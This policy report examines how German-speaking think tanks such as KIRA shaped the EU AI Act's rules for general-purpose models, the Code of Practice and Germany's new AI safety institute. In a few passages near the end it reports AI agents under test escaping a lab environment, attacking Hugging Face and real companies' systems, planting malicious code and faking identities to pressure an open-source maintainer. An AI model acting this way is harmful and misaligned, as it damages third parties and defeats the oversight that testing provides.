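The paper may simply answer the question the ministry asked. The consultation was about data centres, so a discussion of extinction would have been out of place. Helping ministers with a problem they already have may also make them more willing to listen later about one they would rather ignore. KIRA's leaders also sincerely believe that AI will become extremely powerful, which gives them reason to fear both the technology and Germany having no influence over it.

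However, if Germany spent hundreds of billions of euros on leading models, it would become another competitor in a race that already gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety. The Bielefeld workshop's summary called further massive scaling inadvisable. By the study's estimate, KIRA's six million chips would be only about 2.7 per cent of the world's capacity in 2028, so the direct effect on the race might be small. But the study should have discussed this effect, since KIRA is a think tank concerned with AI risks, and it does not.

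The federal government adopted its data centre strategy on 18 March 2026 (Bundesregierung, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, 2026). It would be hard to trace any part of it to KIRA. Industry associations had already asked for cheaper electricity and central coordination, and Fox and colleagues cite them for both.

### Other think tanks

interface, also in Berlin, is the closest neighbour and much larger. Until 2024 it was called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, and under that name it published the 2018 paper by Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues on a national AI strategy. It works on computer chips, cybersecurity, surveillance and online platforms as well as AI, with money from foundations and public bodies. Advanced AI is one of its subjects, and catastrophic risk is only a part of that.

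The two organizations disagree about how much capacity to build. Julia Hess, a chip specialist at interface, which has the wider remit, wrote in May 2025 that one gigafactory was enough for the time being and that Germany should plan prudently instead of big. Fox and colleagues, whose organization is concerned with AI risk, recommend far more capacity than one gigafactory could provide. They cite Hess's article for its cost estimate of €6–8 billion per gigafactory, which is higher than the EU's €3–5 billion.

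Pour Demain, a non-profit think tank in Switzerland, has a similar approach to KIRA's. It makes proposals on AI and biological risks to Swiss politicians and in Brussels. Switzerland is not an EU member, so it has no vote on the AI Act, but Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU have to follow it.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva works with diplomats and the United Nations. Its founders came from the effective altruism movement, and "Longterm" in its name refers to the interests of future generations. The institute tries to give diplomats from countries without a large AI company, who may never meet a developer, enough knowledge to negotiate. This work is slower than sending an article to the Chancellery and three ministries, and its results are even harder to measure.

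Switzerland has no equivalent of the German Lobbyregister, so there are no official staffing figures for the two Swiss organizations comparable to KIRA's 2.25 FTE. The three think tanks differ mainly in their audiences. KIRA mostly addresses the federal government in Berlin, Pour Demain addresses policymakers in Bern and Brussels, and the Simon Institute addresses the UN. Together with the AI team at interface, they cover most of the places where a German or Swiss official might hear about advanced AI, but each has few staff.

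### Does talk of existential risk help the AI industry?

AlgorithmWatch, an organization in Berlin and Zurich, investigates how automated systems affect people. It has criticized talk of existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity), arguing that it serves the companies that build AI.

The reasoning is that a company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Politicians who worry about a future superintelligence have less time to deal with software that rejects job applicants today. And if the technology is that dangerous, the companies can present themselves as the only people who understand it well enough to write the rules.

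This criticism is about who benefits from talk of the danger, and it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Since AlgorithmWatch first made the argument, models from Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into real companies' systems during tests, so some of the danger that was once speculative has now been reported in the news. The criticism would still matter if the danger were real, because an organization can be right about a risk and still be useful to the wrong people.

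If AlgorithmWatch means that people who talk about catastrophe want to spare the industry regulation, the criticism does not fit KIRA. During the negotiations over the AI Act, KIRA asked for binding transparency and evaluation duties for the providers of general-purpose models as well as the businesses that use them. Companies do not usually fund groups that call for binding duties on them, and no AI company is among KIRA's named donors.

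The reply does not address officials' limited attention. A duty to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities does not help the rejected job applicant. Ministries have few officials who understand AI, and meetings with KIRA leave them less time for AlgorithmWatch. KIRA could argue, with some truth, that the same transparency duties help both causes, but its later papers are about national security and computing capacity and offer little to people affected by unfair algorithmic decisions today.

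Binding duties can also benefit large companies, because OpenAI or Google can afford an evaluations department more easily than a new competitor can. The AI Act reduces this problem by reserving its strictest duties for the most capable models, whose developers are usually well funded.

The computing study is harder to defend against AlgorithmWatch's criticism. In it, KIRA asks for what the industry itself wants, including cheaper electricity, faster permits, state support for data centres and little bureaucracy in implementing the AI Act. Operators from outside Europe would also benefit, because Fox and colleagues want only 200,000 H100 equivalents to be in European hands. Under their second option, American cloud companies could build and run most of the other 3.2 million.

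## What did these organizations do on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models?

In 2023 KIRA campaigned for binding rules on the most capable AI models, while the German government was trying to keep such rules out of the AI Act. The final Act closely resembles what KIRA asked for, but much larger institutions wanted the same thing, so KIRA probably made little difference. German-speaking experts had a more direct role in 2024 and 2025, when the European Commission chose several to help write the Code of Practice.

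### What providers have to do

The Act's chapter on GPAI models has applied since 2 August 2025. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market has four main duties:

- It documents how it trained and tested the model, and shows regulators the documents on request.
- It tells companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
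- It publishes a summary of the training data.

Providers of open-source models don't have to meet the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk. LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that publishes training data, had asked for lighter treatment of such models, partly on safety grounds. Its *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* warned that the draft could stifle open-source research, which it described as essential for developing and studying large models safely.

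The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties. It must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks to the EU as a whole. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, and protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and intrusion.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A rough formula gives the total for a language model:

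C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to predict a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

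For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

In the Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *AI Act – aktueller Stand und Ausblick* (2023), held during the final negotiations, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), discussed where to set the training-compute threshold. Spain, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, had first proposed 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Hacker preferred 10²⁴ because he thought the Spanish figure would probably exclude GPT-4 and every other model then available. For a model trained on 15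 trillion tokens, the Spanish threshold corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters and Hacker's to 11 billion.

Training compute is easy to estimate, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold, although V3 performed about as well as some models above it.

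The Act addresses this problem by treating the threshold as a presumption. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it if other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users, suggests that the model is just as capable.

### Three governments against binding rules

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, dealt with AI systems for particular purposes. ChatGPT then made general-purpose models an urgent subject. By the end of October 2023, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament seemed close to agreeing on basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

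The talks broke down in the second week of November. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, dates the setback to 9 November, when opponents of any rules for foundation models spoke up in a Council working group on telecommunications. According to the news summaries in Table.Media's *Künstliche Intelligenz-Verordnung*, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. The two accounts probably describe consecutive days of the same dispute.

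On 17 November BDI and MEDEF, the main industry federations of Germany and France, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach, as Visser reported. Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper the next day. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* sets out what they wanted:

1. The Act would contain no rules for foundation models as such. It would regulate AI systems and their uses.
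2. Developers would follow a code of conduct. They would publish data sheets on each model, with its intended uses and the results of studies on bias.
3. A European body would draw up guidelines.
4. Nobody would face sanctions at first. Sanctions would become possible only after repeated breaches of the code.

The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), they would have set up a sanctions regime only after systematic breaches and a "proper" analysis of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official told Euractiv that their paper was "a declaration of war".

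Members of the Parliament refused to give up the rules. Visser reported in one of the summaries that by 21 November it was clear the Council would have no qualified majority for the rules while the three largest member states opposed them. Each side could therefore block the other, and European elections were due in June 2024.

### The companies' case

Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris had the most to lose, because they were developing their own language models and hoped to compete with OpenAI and Google. The law firm Taylor Wessing and Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, both attribute the governments' change of course to pressure from national AI companies. Bareis criticized the joint paper in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

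The associations nevertheless had serious arguments. Bitkom supported the joint paper on 23 November. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, objected that the two-tier approach classified models by size, which does not measure risk, and that a developer cannot foresee or prevent everything other companies will do with its model. Citing the EU's data protection law, which companies still found unclear after five years, he wanted the negotiators to put thoroughness before speed. On the same day, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), the European technology association, argued in a joint letter that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact".

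The argument about size has held up fairly well, as DeepSeek's model shows. The argument about foresight is weaker, because a developer can test whether its model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent even if it cannot predict every use. A company that builds a customer service program on the model is much less able to run that test.

The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association), which represents more than 400 AI companies, agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on risky applications, in an English statement of 30 November (German AI Association, 2023). It feared that high costs and the disclosure of trade secrets would put European developers at a disadvantage, and it considered classifying models by computing operations inflexible and impractical. In June, its head, Daniel Abbou, had signed *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), in which businesses asked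 for the draft to be revised.

But most of the association's members use other companies' foundation models instead of developing their own, and many are small. If such a company builds a medical program on a poorly documented model, it has to meet the legal requirements for the program without knowing how the model works, and it may be liable for the model's mistakes. The association therefore expected many companies to avoid the technology. Others would buy from the largest developers, which can afford to promise customers protection from lawsuits. Weak duties for developers could therefore also hurt Aleph Alpha.

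The KI Bundesverband therefore supported a defined list of minimum requirements for foundation model developers, mainly on documentation and transparency. This position was closer to the Parliament's than to the joint paper's. But the association rejected a separate category for models with systemic risk.

The Commission later addressed part of the small companies' problem in its guidelines. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than an ordinary German software company would use.

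### Data protection authorities and the poll

The DSK, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, opposed the government's position on 29 November. In *Regulierung von KI* (2023), it demanded that the Act assign responsibility along the chain from the developer to the user. It argued that this was the only way to protect the fundamental rights of people whose data AI systems process, and that legal uncertainty would harm small and medium-sized companies in particular. Despite their very different interests, the DSK and the KI Bundesverband both concluded that a model's developer must not leave all the duties to its customers.

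On the same day, the campaign group ControlAI published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in four countries, including Germany. Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than two thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models and over 80 per cent wanted the companies that create AI models to be liable for damage. ControlAI chose the questions, and few respondents can have had a firm opinion on how to divide liability between a model's developer and its users. Still, the poll contains no evidence that German voters were demanding self-regulation.

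### The experts' letter of 28 November

AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November. Bareis quotes their warning that if the AI Act no longer covered foundation models, people would regard the weakened or failed law as "a historic failure".

Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, describes what is almost certainly the same letter. It came from an international group of scientists that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. They urged Germany to accept rules for foundation models and gave two main reasons:

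- Small and medium-sized companies cannot afford the liability and the compliance costs that come with an unsafe model. Exempting the models would therefore hold back innovation.
- Only the developer knows the training data, the safeguards and the likely weaknesses of a model. If the developer doesn't reduce the risks, nobody else can, and millions of people may be in danger.

The first argument suited a government that wanted to protect German business, and it is nearly the same as the KI Bundesverband's. The second is the stronger argument about catastrophic risk, because rules for applications are not enough when a criminal can use a model to plan an attack with a virus without registering an application with the authorities.

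It is unclear whether KIRA or any other German-speaking organization had a part in the letter, because neither Computable nor Bareis names the people who drafted or organized it or gives a full list of signatories. Computable quotes Wil van der Aalst, a professor in Aachen, who feared that one language model could become as dominant as Google's search engine, but it does not report whether he signed.

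Two days earlier, Atomium, a European organization for science and democracy, had addressed a separate letter to President Macron, Prime Minister Meloni and Chancellor Scholz. According to Davies, that letter was mainly about human rights, and its signatories warned that companies regulating themselves might put profits before public safety.

### Would the rules have been too expensive?

Hacker answered the complaint about costs with a new study by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. According to the study, developing a top model, one trained with at least 10²⁴ operations, cost about €60 million, and complying with the Parliament's proposal would add about 1 per cent, or €600,000. He thought Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford this too, since the proposed rules mostly required what good developers already did.

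The percentage is plausible for expensive models but would be higher for cheaper ones, because a test for dangerous capabilities costs about the same whether the model cost €5 million or €60 million. This is a good reason to apply the strictest rules only to the most powerful models.

Hacker also doubted that self-regulation would last, because an AI company could leave a voluntary arrangement it no longer liked, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke at the same briefing, rejected the claim that developers cannot foresee the risks of general-purpose models. She argued that if a technology has so many uses that nobody can estimate the dangers, it is high-risk by definition. She compared the three governments' approach to leaving lead in a contaminated mountain spring and making every household install a filter.

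Wachter warned against relying on red-teaming, a central part of the rules for the strongest models. She likened it to inspecting a house by questioning the doorman. Testers who can only send questions to a model may discover that it explains how to build a bomb, but they don't find out what else it contains. She wanted auditors to have much deeper access to the models.

### KIRA's position and the December agreement

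Visser interviewed Daniel Privitera, KIRA's director, on 24 November, six days after the joint paper. Privitera wanted to limit strict rules to the strongest AI models and argued that letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe.

This was a reply to the German government, which wanted to protect Aleph Alpha, whose largest model at the time had about 70 billion parameters. Even with 15 trillion training tokens, a model of that size would stay below 10²⁵ operations, as the first calculation above shows. A two-tier law would therefore put the strictest duties on OpenAI and Google and mostly spare Aleph Alpha, whereas self-regulation would free the American companies too.

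According to its entry in the Lobbyregister, KIRA also wanted binding transparency and evaluation duties for GPAI providers and urged the federal government to vote in the Council for the agreement negotiators reached in December 2023.

The final Act is much closer to KIRA's position than to the government's:

| | Joint paper | KI Bundesverband | KIRA | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for GPAI models | Code of conduct | Minimum legal requirements | Binding duties | Binding duties |
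| Stricter rules for the strongest models | No | No | Yes | Yes, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Fines | Only after repeated breaches | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, since August 2026 |

### Can KIRA take credit for the outcome?

There is little evidence that Privitera's interview led to the two-tier system. Before it appeared, the Parliament and the Spanish presidency had already proposed such a system, and BDI and MEDEF had written to the negotiators to oppose it. Hacker believed that the December compromise followed a Spanish proposal of 28 November, and he welcomed it as a defeat for the "fundamental opposition" of Germany, France and Italy. If he was right, most of the credit belongs to Parliament's negotiators, who would not accept an Act without these rules, and to the Spanish officials who found wording that both sides could accept.

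The experts' letter can't explain the Spanish proposal either, because the two have the same date. But the letter, the DSK's statement, ControlAI's poll, and criticism from other think tanks may each have made it harder for Berlin to hold out during the following ten days. For example, *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, pointed out that the joint paper would regulate everyday uses and smaller businesses while the few companies behind the most powerful models regulated themselves.

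The public register does little to settle the matter. KIRA first registered on 2 January 2024, after the December agreement. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026) dates KIRA's own description of its AI Act work to 11 April 2024, so KIRA wrote it knowing how the dispute had ended. KIRA lists no written submission on the Act, although it lists one each for its later work on the AI security institute and on computing capacity. The duty to file such papers only began in March 2024, so KIRA may well have sent the government something earlier without having to list it.

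KIRA was also a very small participant. It was eight months old when the dispute began, while BDI speaks for much of German industry. At most, the evidence shows that KIRA took the right side early, explained it well to readers in Berlin, and added German support to a position that came mostly from Brussels and Madrid. This is useful work, especially when nearly all of a government's own experts and the associations it listens to are telling it the opposite, but the evidence doesn't show that it changed the law.

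### Was Germany the "ultimate swing vote"?

The December agreement still needed the member states' approval. SAIGE claims that Germany "acted as the ultimate swing vote" when some major member states were resisting, and so ensured that the Act passed. SAIGE cites this as a reason why safety work in Germany matters.

Germany's vote was in doubt. On 26 January 2024 the KI Bundesverband (2024) expressed surprise at the renewed argument over whether the government would agree. The association still disliked parts of the Act, especially its definition of AI, but called rejection risky because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies without clear rules for months. On the same day, organizations from the cultural, creative and media industries, a sector with 1.2 million core workers, also sent the government an open letter. KIRA was one of several groups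 that addressed the government that month, and by far the smallest of these three.

The government announced at the end of January that it would agree to the text. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it.

The Council's voting rules make SAIGE's claim more reasonable than the result suggests, even though a unanimous vote has no swing voter in the ordinary sense. A law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking it takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany has about 19 per cent, France 15 and Italy 13, so together they had far more than enough people to block the law and needed only one more country, of any size.

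France and Italy together had about 28 per cent of the EU's population. To block the Act without Germany, they would have needed a large partner such as Poland, with 8 per cent, and a fourth country. Germany's agreement therefore made the Act much harder to stop, which probably helped persuade the remaining doubters to give in.

SAIGE doesn't mention that ten weeks earlier Germany had been one of the three countries whose opposition stalled the negotiations. Germany helped to save the Act mainly by giving up its own resistance. The episode does support SAIGE's broader point, since a government that can nearly stop a European law is worth trying to persuade.

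### How the Code of Practice came about

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The Code of Practice describes how they can do so. Work on the Code began in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants from AI companies, universities, industry associations and civil society, who commented on drafts and attended online meetings. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, divided into four working groups, wrote the text.

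At least three of them worked in Germany or Austria:

- Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on identifying and assessing systemic risks.
- Daniel Privitera was a vice-chair of the group on technical measures to reduce these risks. Bengio chaired it.
- Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, was co-chair of the group on transparency and copyright and dealt with copyright.

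Peukert's work had little to do with AI safety, and Samwald came from a university. Only Privitera came from one of the German policy organizations concerned with catastrophic risk. He was already working with Bengio on the International AI Safety Report, which probably helps explain why the head of a think tank as small as KIRA got the position.

The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Companies complained that the drafts were too burdensome and went beyond the Act. According to PYMNTS, an American business news site, the United States government also objected formally in April and asked the Commission and several member states to withdraw the Code or revise it substantially. The final version was due in May but appeared on 10 July 2025.

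It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a developer to do the following:

1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and which level of risk it would consider unacceptable.
2. It looks for the systemic risks of each model. It must always examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
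3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. As a rule, it also has to bring in independent evaluators.
4. It compares the results with the limits in its framework and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.
6. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

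The developer must also protect the model's parameters against theft, including by its own employees.

The Code is only as strict as the limits in the first step, which developers largely set themselves. It doesn't specify a maximum probability of catastrophe above which a company has to stop. A regulator can object that a limit is unreasonable, but it would have to argue each case separately. Devising a test for "loss of human control" is even harder than devising the measurements that COMPL-AI, developed in Zurich, attempts for the rest of the Act.

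Nevertheless, the largest AI companies now have to examine loss of control if they follow the Code. The Act's preamble already mentioned problems of control and of alignment with human intentions, along with weapons and cyberattacks. The chairs turned a few of its phrases into a procedure.

The chairs' choice of risks also revived the argument between AI ethics and AI safety. An earlier draft required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. From the third draft on, this was no longer compulsory, although the final Code still asks developers to consider risks to fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch's complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom algorithms harm today seems partly justified here. The chairs could reply that the AI Act has separate rules for software that decides about jobs or credit, while nothing else in it deals with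 a model that helps someone make a virus.

The finished text does not show which sentences Privitera or Samwald wrote or defended. Nine people shared responsibility for the safety chapter, the AI Office supervised the work, and the companies had to be willing to sign the result. Even so, their part in the drafting is much better evidence of influence than KIRA's work on the Act itself. A vice-chair can argue for keeping loss of control on a list in the meetings where the drafters settle it, which offers more influence than a newspaper interview.

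The German Lobbyregister contains nothing about this work, because the Code came from Brussels.

### Did the three governments get their code after all?

They partly got the code of conduct they had wanted, since the detailed rules for the strongest models are now in a voluntary code that companies helped to shape. But the underlying duties are law, so a company that rejects the Code still has to comply with the Act and show the Commission that it does so by other means.

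Most large developers chose to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon did, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused. Aleph Alpha and Mistral also signed, although Germany and France had nearly stopped the Act in their interest. Their signatures make it hard to argue that European developers could not accept any binding rules. The two companies' fears in 2023 may still have been justified, because the final duties are lighter than some earlier proposals, and by 2024 Aleph Alpha had already moved away from competing with the largest models.

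### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the GPAI rules since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do it. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

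The Commission normally begins a case by requesting information, and the company has a right to respond before the Commission decides on a fine. A fine within the first two months would therefore be surprising. Whether the Commission challenges a developer's own definition of unacceptable risk will probably be the first useful sign of how strict it intends to be.

Germany missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its national authorities. Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes the delay to the early end of the governing coalition in late 2024. The delay did not hold up the rules for GPAI models, because the Commission enforces those. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

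## Did German think tanks bring about the national AI safety institute?

KIRA asked the federal government for an AI security institute in March 2025, almost 15 months before the National Security Council decided to create one. The government accepted the basic idea but has adopted few of KIRA's specific proposals so far. The institute follows a British example, and fear of new AI models' hacking abilities explains the timing better than KIRA's campaign does.

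### What does an AI safety institute do?

An AI safety institute tests the most capable AI models and tells its government what they can do. Britain founded the first one in 2023. A typical test goes roughly like this:

1. A developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. The institute usually has no power to demand this.
2. The testers reduce the model's safeguards and give it tools, sometimes including the open internet. They want to know what it could do for someone who had got around the safeguards.
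3. They set it dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network.
4. They report the results to the government and usually to the developer, which decides for itself whether to change anything.

In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) points out that an institute that criticizes a company too forcefully may lose access to the company's next model. The company can also mention the government's tests in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found.

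Testing can also do harm. In July 2026 an AI agent that the British institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it, although its own staff later noticed what had happened and made it public.

A regulator, by contrast, can order a company to do something. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), or Federal Network Agency, has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany. It also advises small companies on the Act and is setting up a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they can test new AI systems.

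The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models and evaluates them itself, so its work overlaps with a national institute's. But as Fox and Leicht of KIRA noted, it has no mandate for national security. Pralle and colleagues add that the AI Act defines systemic risk by the effect on the EU market, not by the danger to a single member state. The German government therefore cannot count on the AI Office to find out whether a new model could help attackers shut down German power stations.

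### KIRA's campaign

KIRA took up the subject in October 2024. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, Privitera and Leicht (2024) praised other countries for quickly setting up AI security authorities and recruiting top technical talent. They saw far too little of this determination in Germany, which still had to implement the AI Act.

In a more specific article from March 2025, which KIRA sent to the Chancellery and three ministries, Fox and Leicht called for an institute with no more than three tasks: spotting new developments in AI early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on threats involving AI.

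The think tanks reminded the government of a promise it had made in 2024, when Germany joined nine other countries and the EU in recommending that states set up AI safety institutes. By March 2025, according to Fox and Leicht, Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network of these institutes.

Their other main argument was that, without its own experts, Germany depended on Britain or the United States to share important findings in time, including those that mattered mainly to British or American security. Foreign institutes would also need someone in Berlin who could understand the information and act on it. This argument is persuasive even to officials who think loss of control is science fiction, because it applies equally to ordinary cyberattacks.

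Fox and Leicht did not want a conventional government agency. They proposed a GmbH, a limited company, owned by the federal government. Their example was SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds high-risk technology projects. Pralle and colleagues, who also favour a GmbH, explain what this would change:

- **Pay:** Federally funded bodies normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. The SPRIND Act of 2023 lets the company make exceptions when it has compelling reasons. An AI institute could use the same freedom to compete with technology companies for researchers.
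- **Budget:** SPRIND may manage 30 per cent of its annual federal money flexibly and carry it over into later years. With €75 million a year, an institute could move up to €22.5 million in this way, for example if an important model appeared in January instead of November.

Neither freedom comes automatically with the legal form. Parliament would have to write them into a law, as it did for SPRIND.

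KIRA summarizes its campaign in the Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025), where it explicitly asks for the exemption on pay and for access to classified material at a later stage. The article had called only for competitive conditions for staff and had not mentioned classified material. KIRA made the entry in March 2025, but the current version dates from 30 June 2026, so KIRA may have added these points later.

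### Who else asked for an institute?

KIRA called for an institute early, but others did too. Fox and Leicht themselves mentioned a then-recent open letter in which well-known German AI researchers called for one. Another group of researchers proposed an institute with a broader remit in October 2025, according to Pralle and colleagues. Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, also called for one in February 2026.

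The industry associations came later. Bitkom published its position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, in June 2026. Its proposals were close to KIRA's. It called for a federally owned GmbH with an exemption on pay, access to classified material in the medium term and no regulatory powers. Bitkom wanted at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, which the government would release only as the institute hired top experts.

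Bitkom said the institute should study offensive cyber capabilities, misuse for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. These are nearly the same four risks that the Code of Practice requires developers to examine. KIRA's article had left out loss of control, so on this point Bitkom, an industry association, was closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than KIRA, an AI safety think tank.

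Bitkom and KIRA both took the British institute as their model, and anyone who wanted to copy it in Germany would soon face the same rules on public-sector pay. Bitkom may have read KIRA's article, but their proposals could be similar even if it had not. Bitkom also wrote that the government was already planning an institute, so its paper was about how to design one, not whether to have one.

The KI Bundesverband made its request three weeks after the decision. Its Lobbyregister entry of 29 June, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), calls for a national institute to prepare Germany for cyberattacks that use AI. According to a statement in the Lobbyregister with much the same demands, Europe has had no access to the models in question and does not reliably know what they can do.

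OpenAI declared its support on 5 August in the Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) and offered to share its experience from other countries. Its support is understandable because an institute without regulatory powers cannot fine OpenAI or stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI may also want competent testers outside the company. Neither its entry nor the KI Bundesverband's is evidence of what caused the decision.

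Researchers at DFKI disagree with Bitkom about what the institute should study. According to Wählisch, they want it to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and law enforcement. Bitkom wants to leave employment law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them.

Bitkom's narrower mandate would make it easier to hire specialists and work with developers. The broader mandate would reach more of the people AI already affects, but a new institute with a small staff could hardly both test models for bioweapons knowledge and inspect hospital software.

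### The decision of June 2026

The National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June to create the institute, mainly for cybersecurity reasons. *Germany to create AI safety agency*, in the Bahraini newspaper The Daily Tribune, reports that the Council had first assessed what the most advanced models meant for Germany's cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* also gives cybersecurity as a purpose, along with closer cooperation with similar institutes abroad.

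Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, was the model that most worried people in Germany. Wählisch reports a public debate about whether criminals could use it to attack the country's financial system. Bitkom cited the model's new cyber capabilities as a reason for a German institute and referred to the British institute's evaluation of it. The comparison was awkward for the German government, which had to rely on other people's findings about Mythos while the British government had findings from its own experts.

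Digital minister Karsten Wildberger named the British institute as the model the next day, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. This was premature, because the German institute had been decided on but not yet set up, while the British one had, by Bitkom's own figures, more than 250 employees and an annual budget of over €76 million.

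### AISI Deutschland's first months

AISI Deutschland officially started work in Berlin on 31 August, "without a photo opportunity", according to dpa-AFX. A spokesperson for the digital ministry had confirmed in early August that its core, which consists of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency, was operating.

In their joint announcement, the interior and digital ministries directed the institute to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, advise the government, make the country more resilient, and work with European and transatlantic partners on common standards. According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the city marketing agency's summary of the federal announcement, the two authorities are looking mainly at cyber risks and "increasingly" at loss of control. Catastrophic-risk organizations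 will welcome this, but how much staff time either subject gets is unclear.

The government has not published the institute's budget or staff numbers. In its answer to a parliamentary question in late October, the government said it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organization, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's summary, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). It wants to expand the institute step by step.

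The federal budget provides little evidence on this question. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, a November 2026 article on netzpolitik.org, reports that only three of more than 80 budget items in the digital ministry's section mention AI by name. Other AI spending is often included in items that also fund other things. Money for the institute could therefore come from the existing budgets of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency without being listed separately.

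The €250 million reported in October is the upper limit of a contract for secure AI platform services for the state, not the institute's budget. The figure appeared in *Bundesregierung*, a report by the technology blog mobiFlip on two government answers to parliament.

The institute has apparently not tested Mythos either. According to mobiFlip, the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about the model but had not tested it itself by late October. The BSI had examined the July incident in which an OpenAI test model escaped from its lab environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This work is useful, but investigating an attack afterwards is much less demanding than testing a model before its release.

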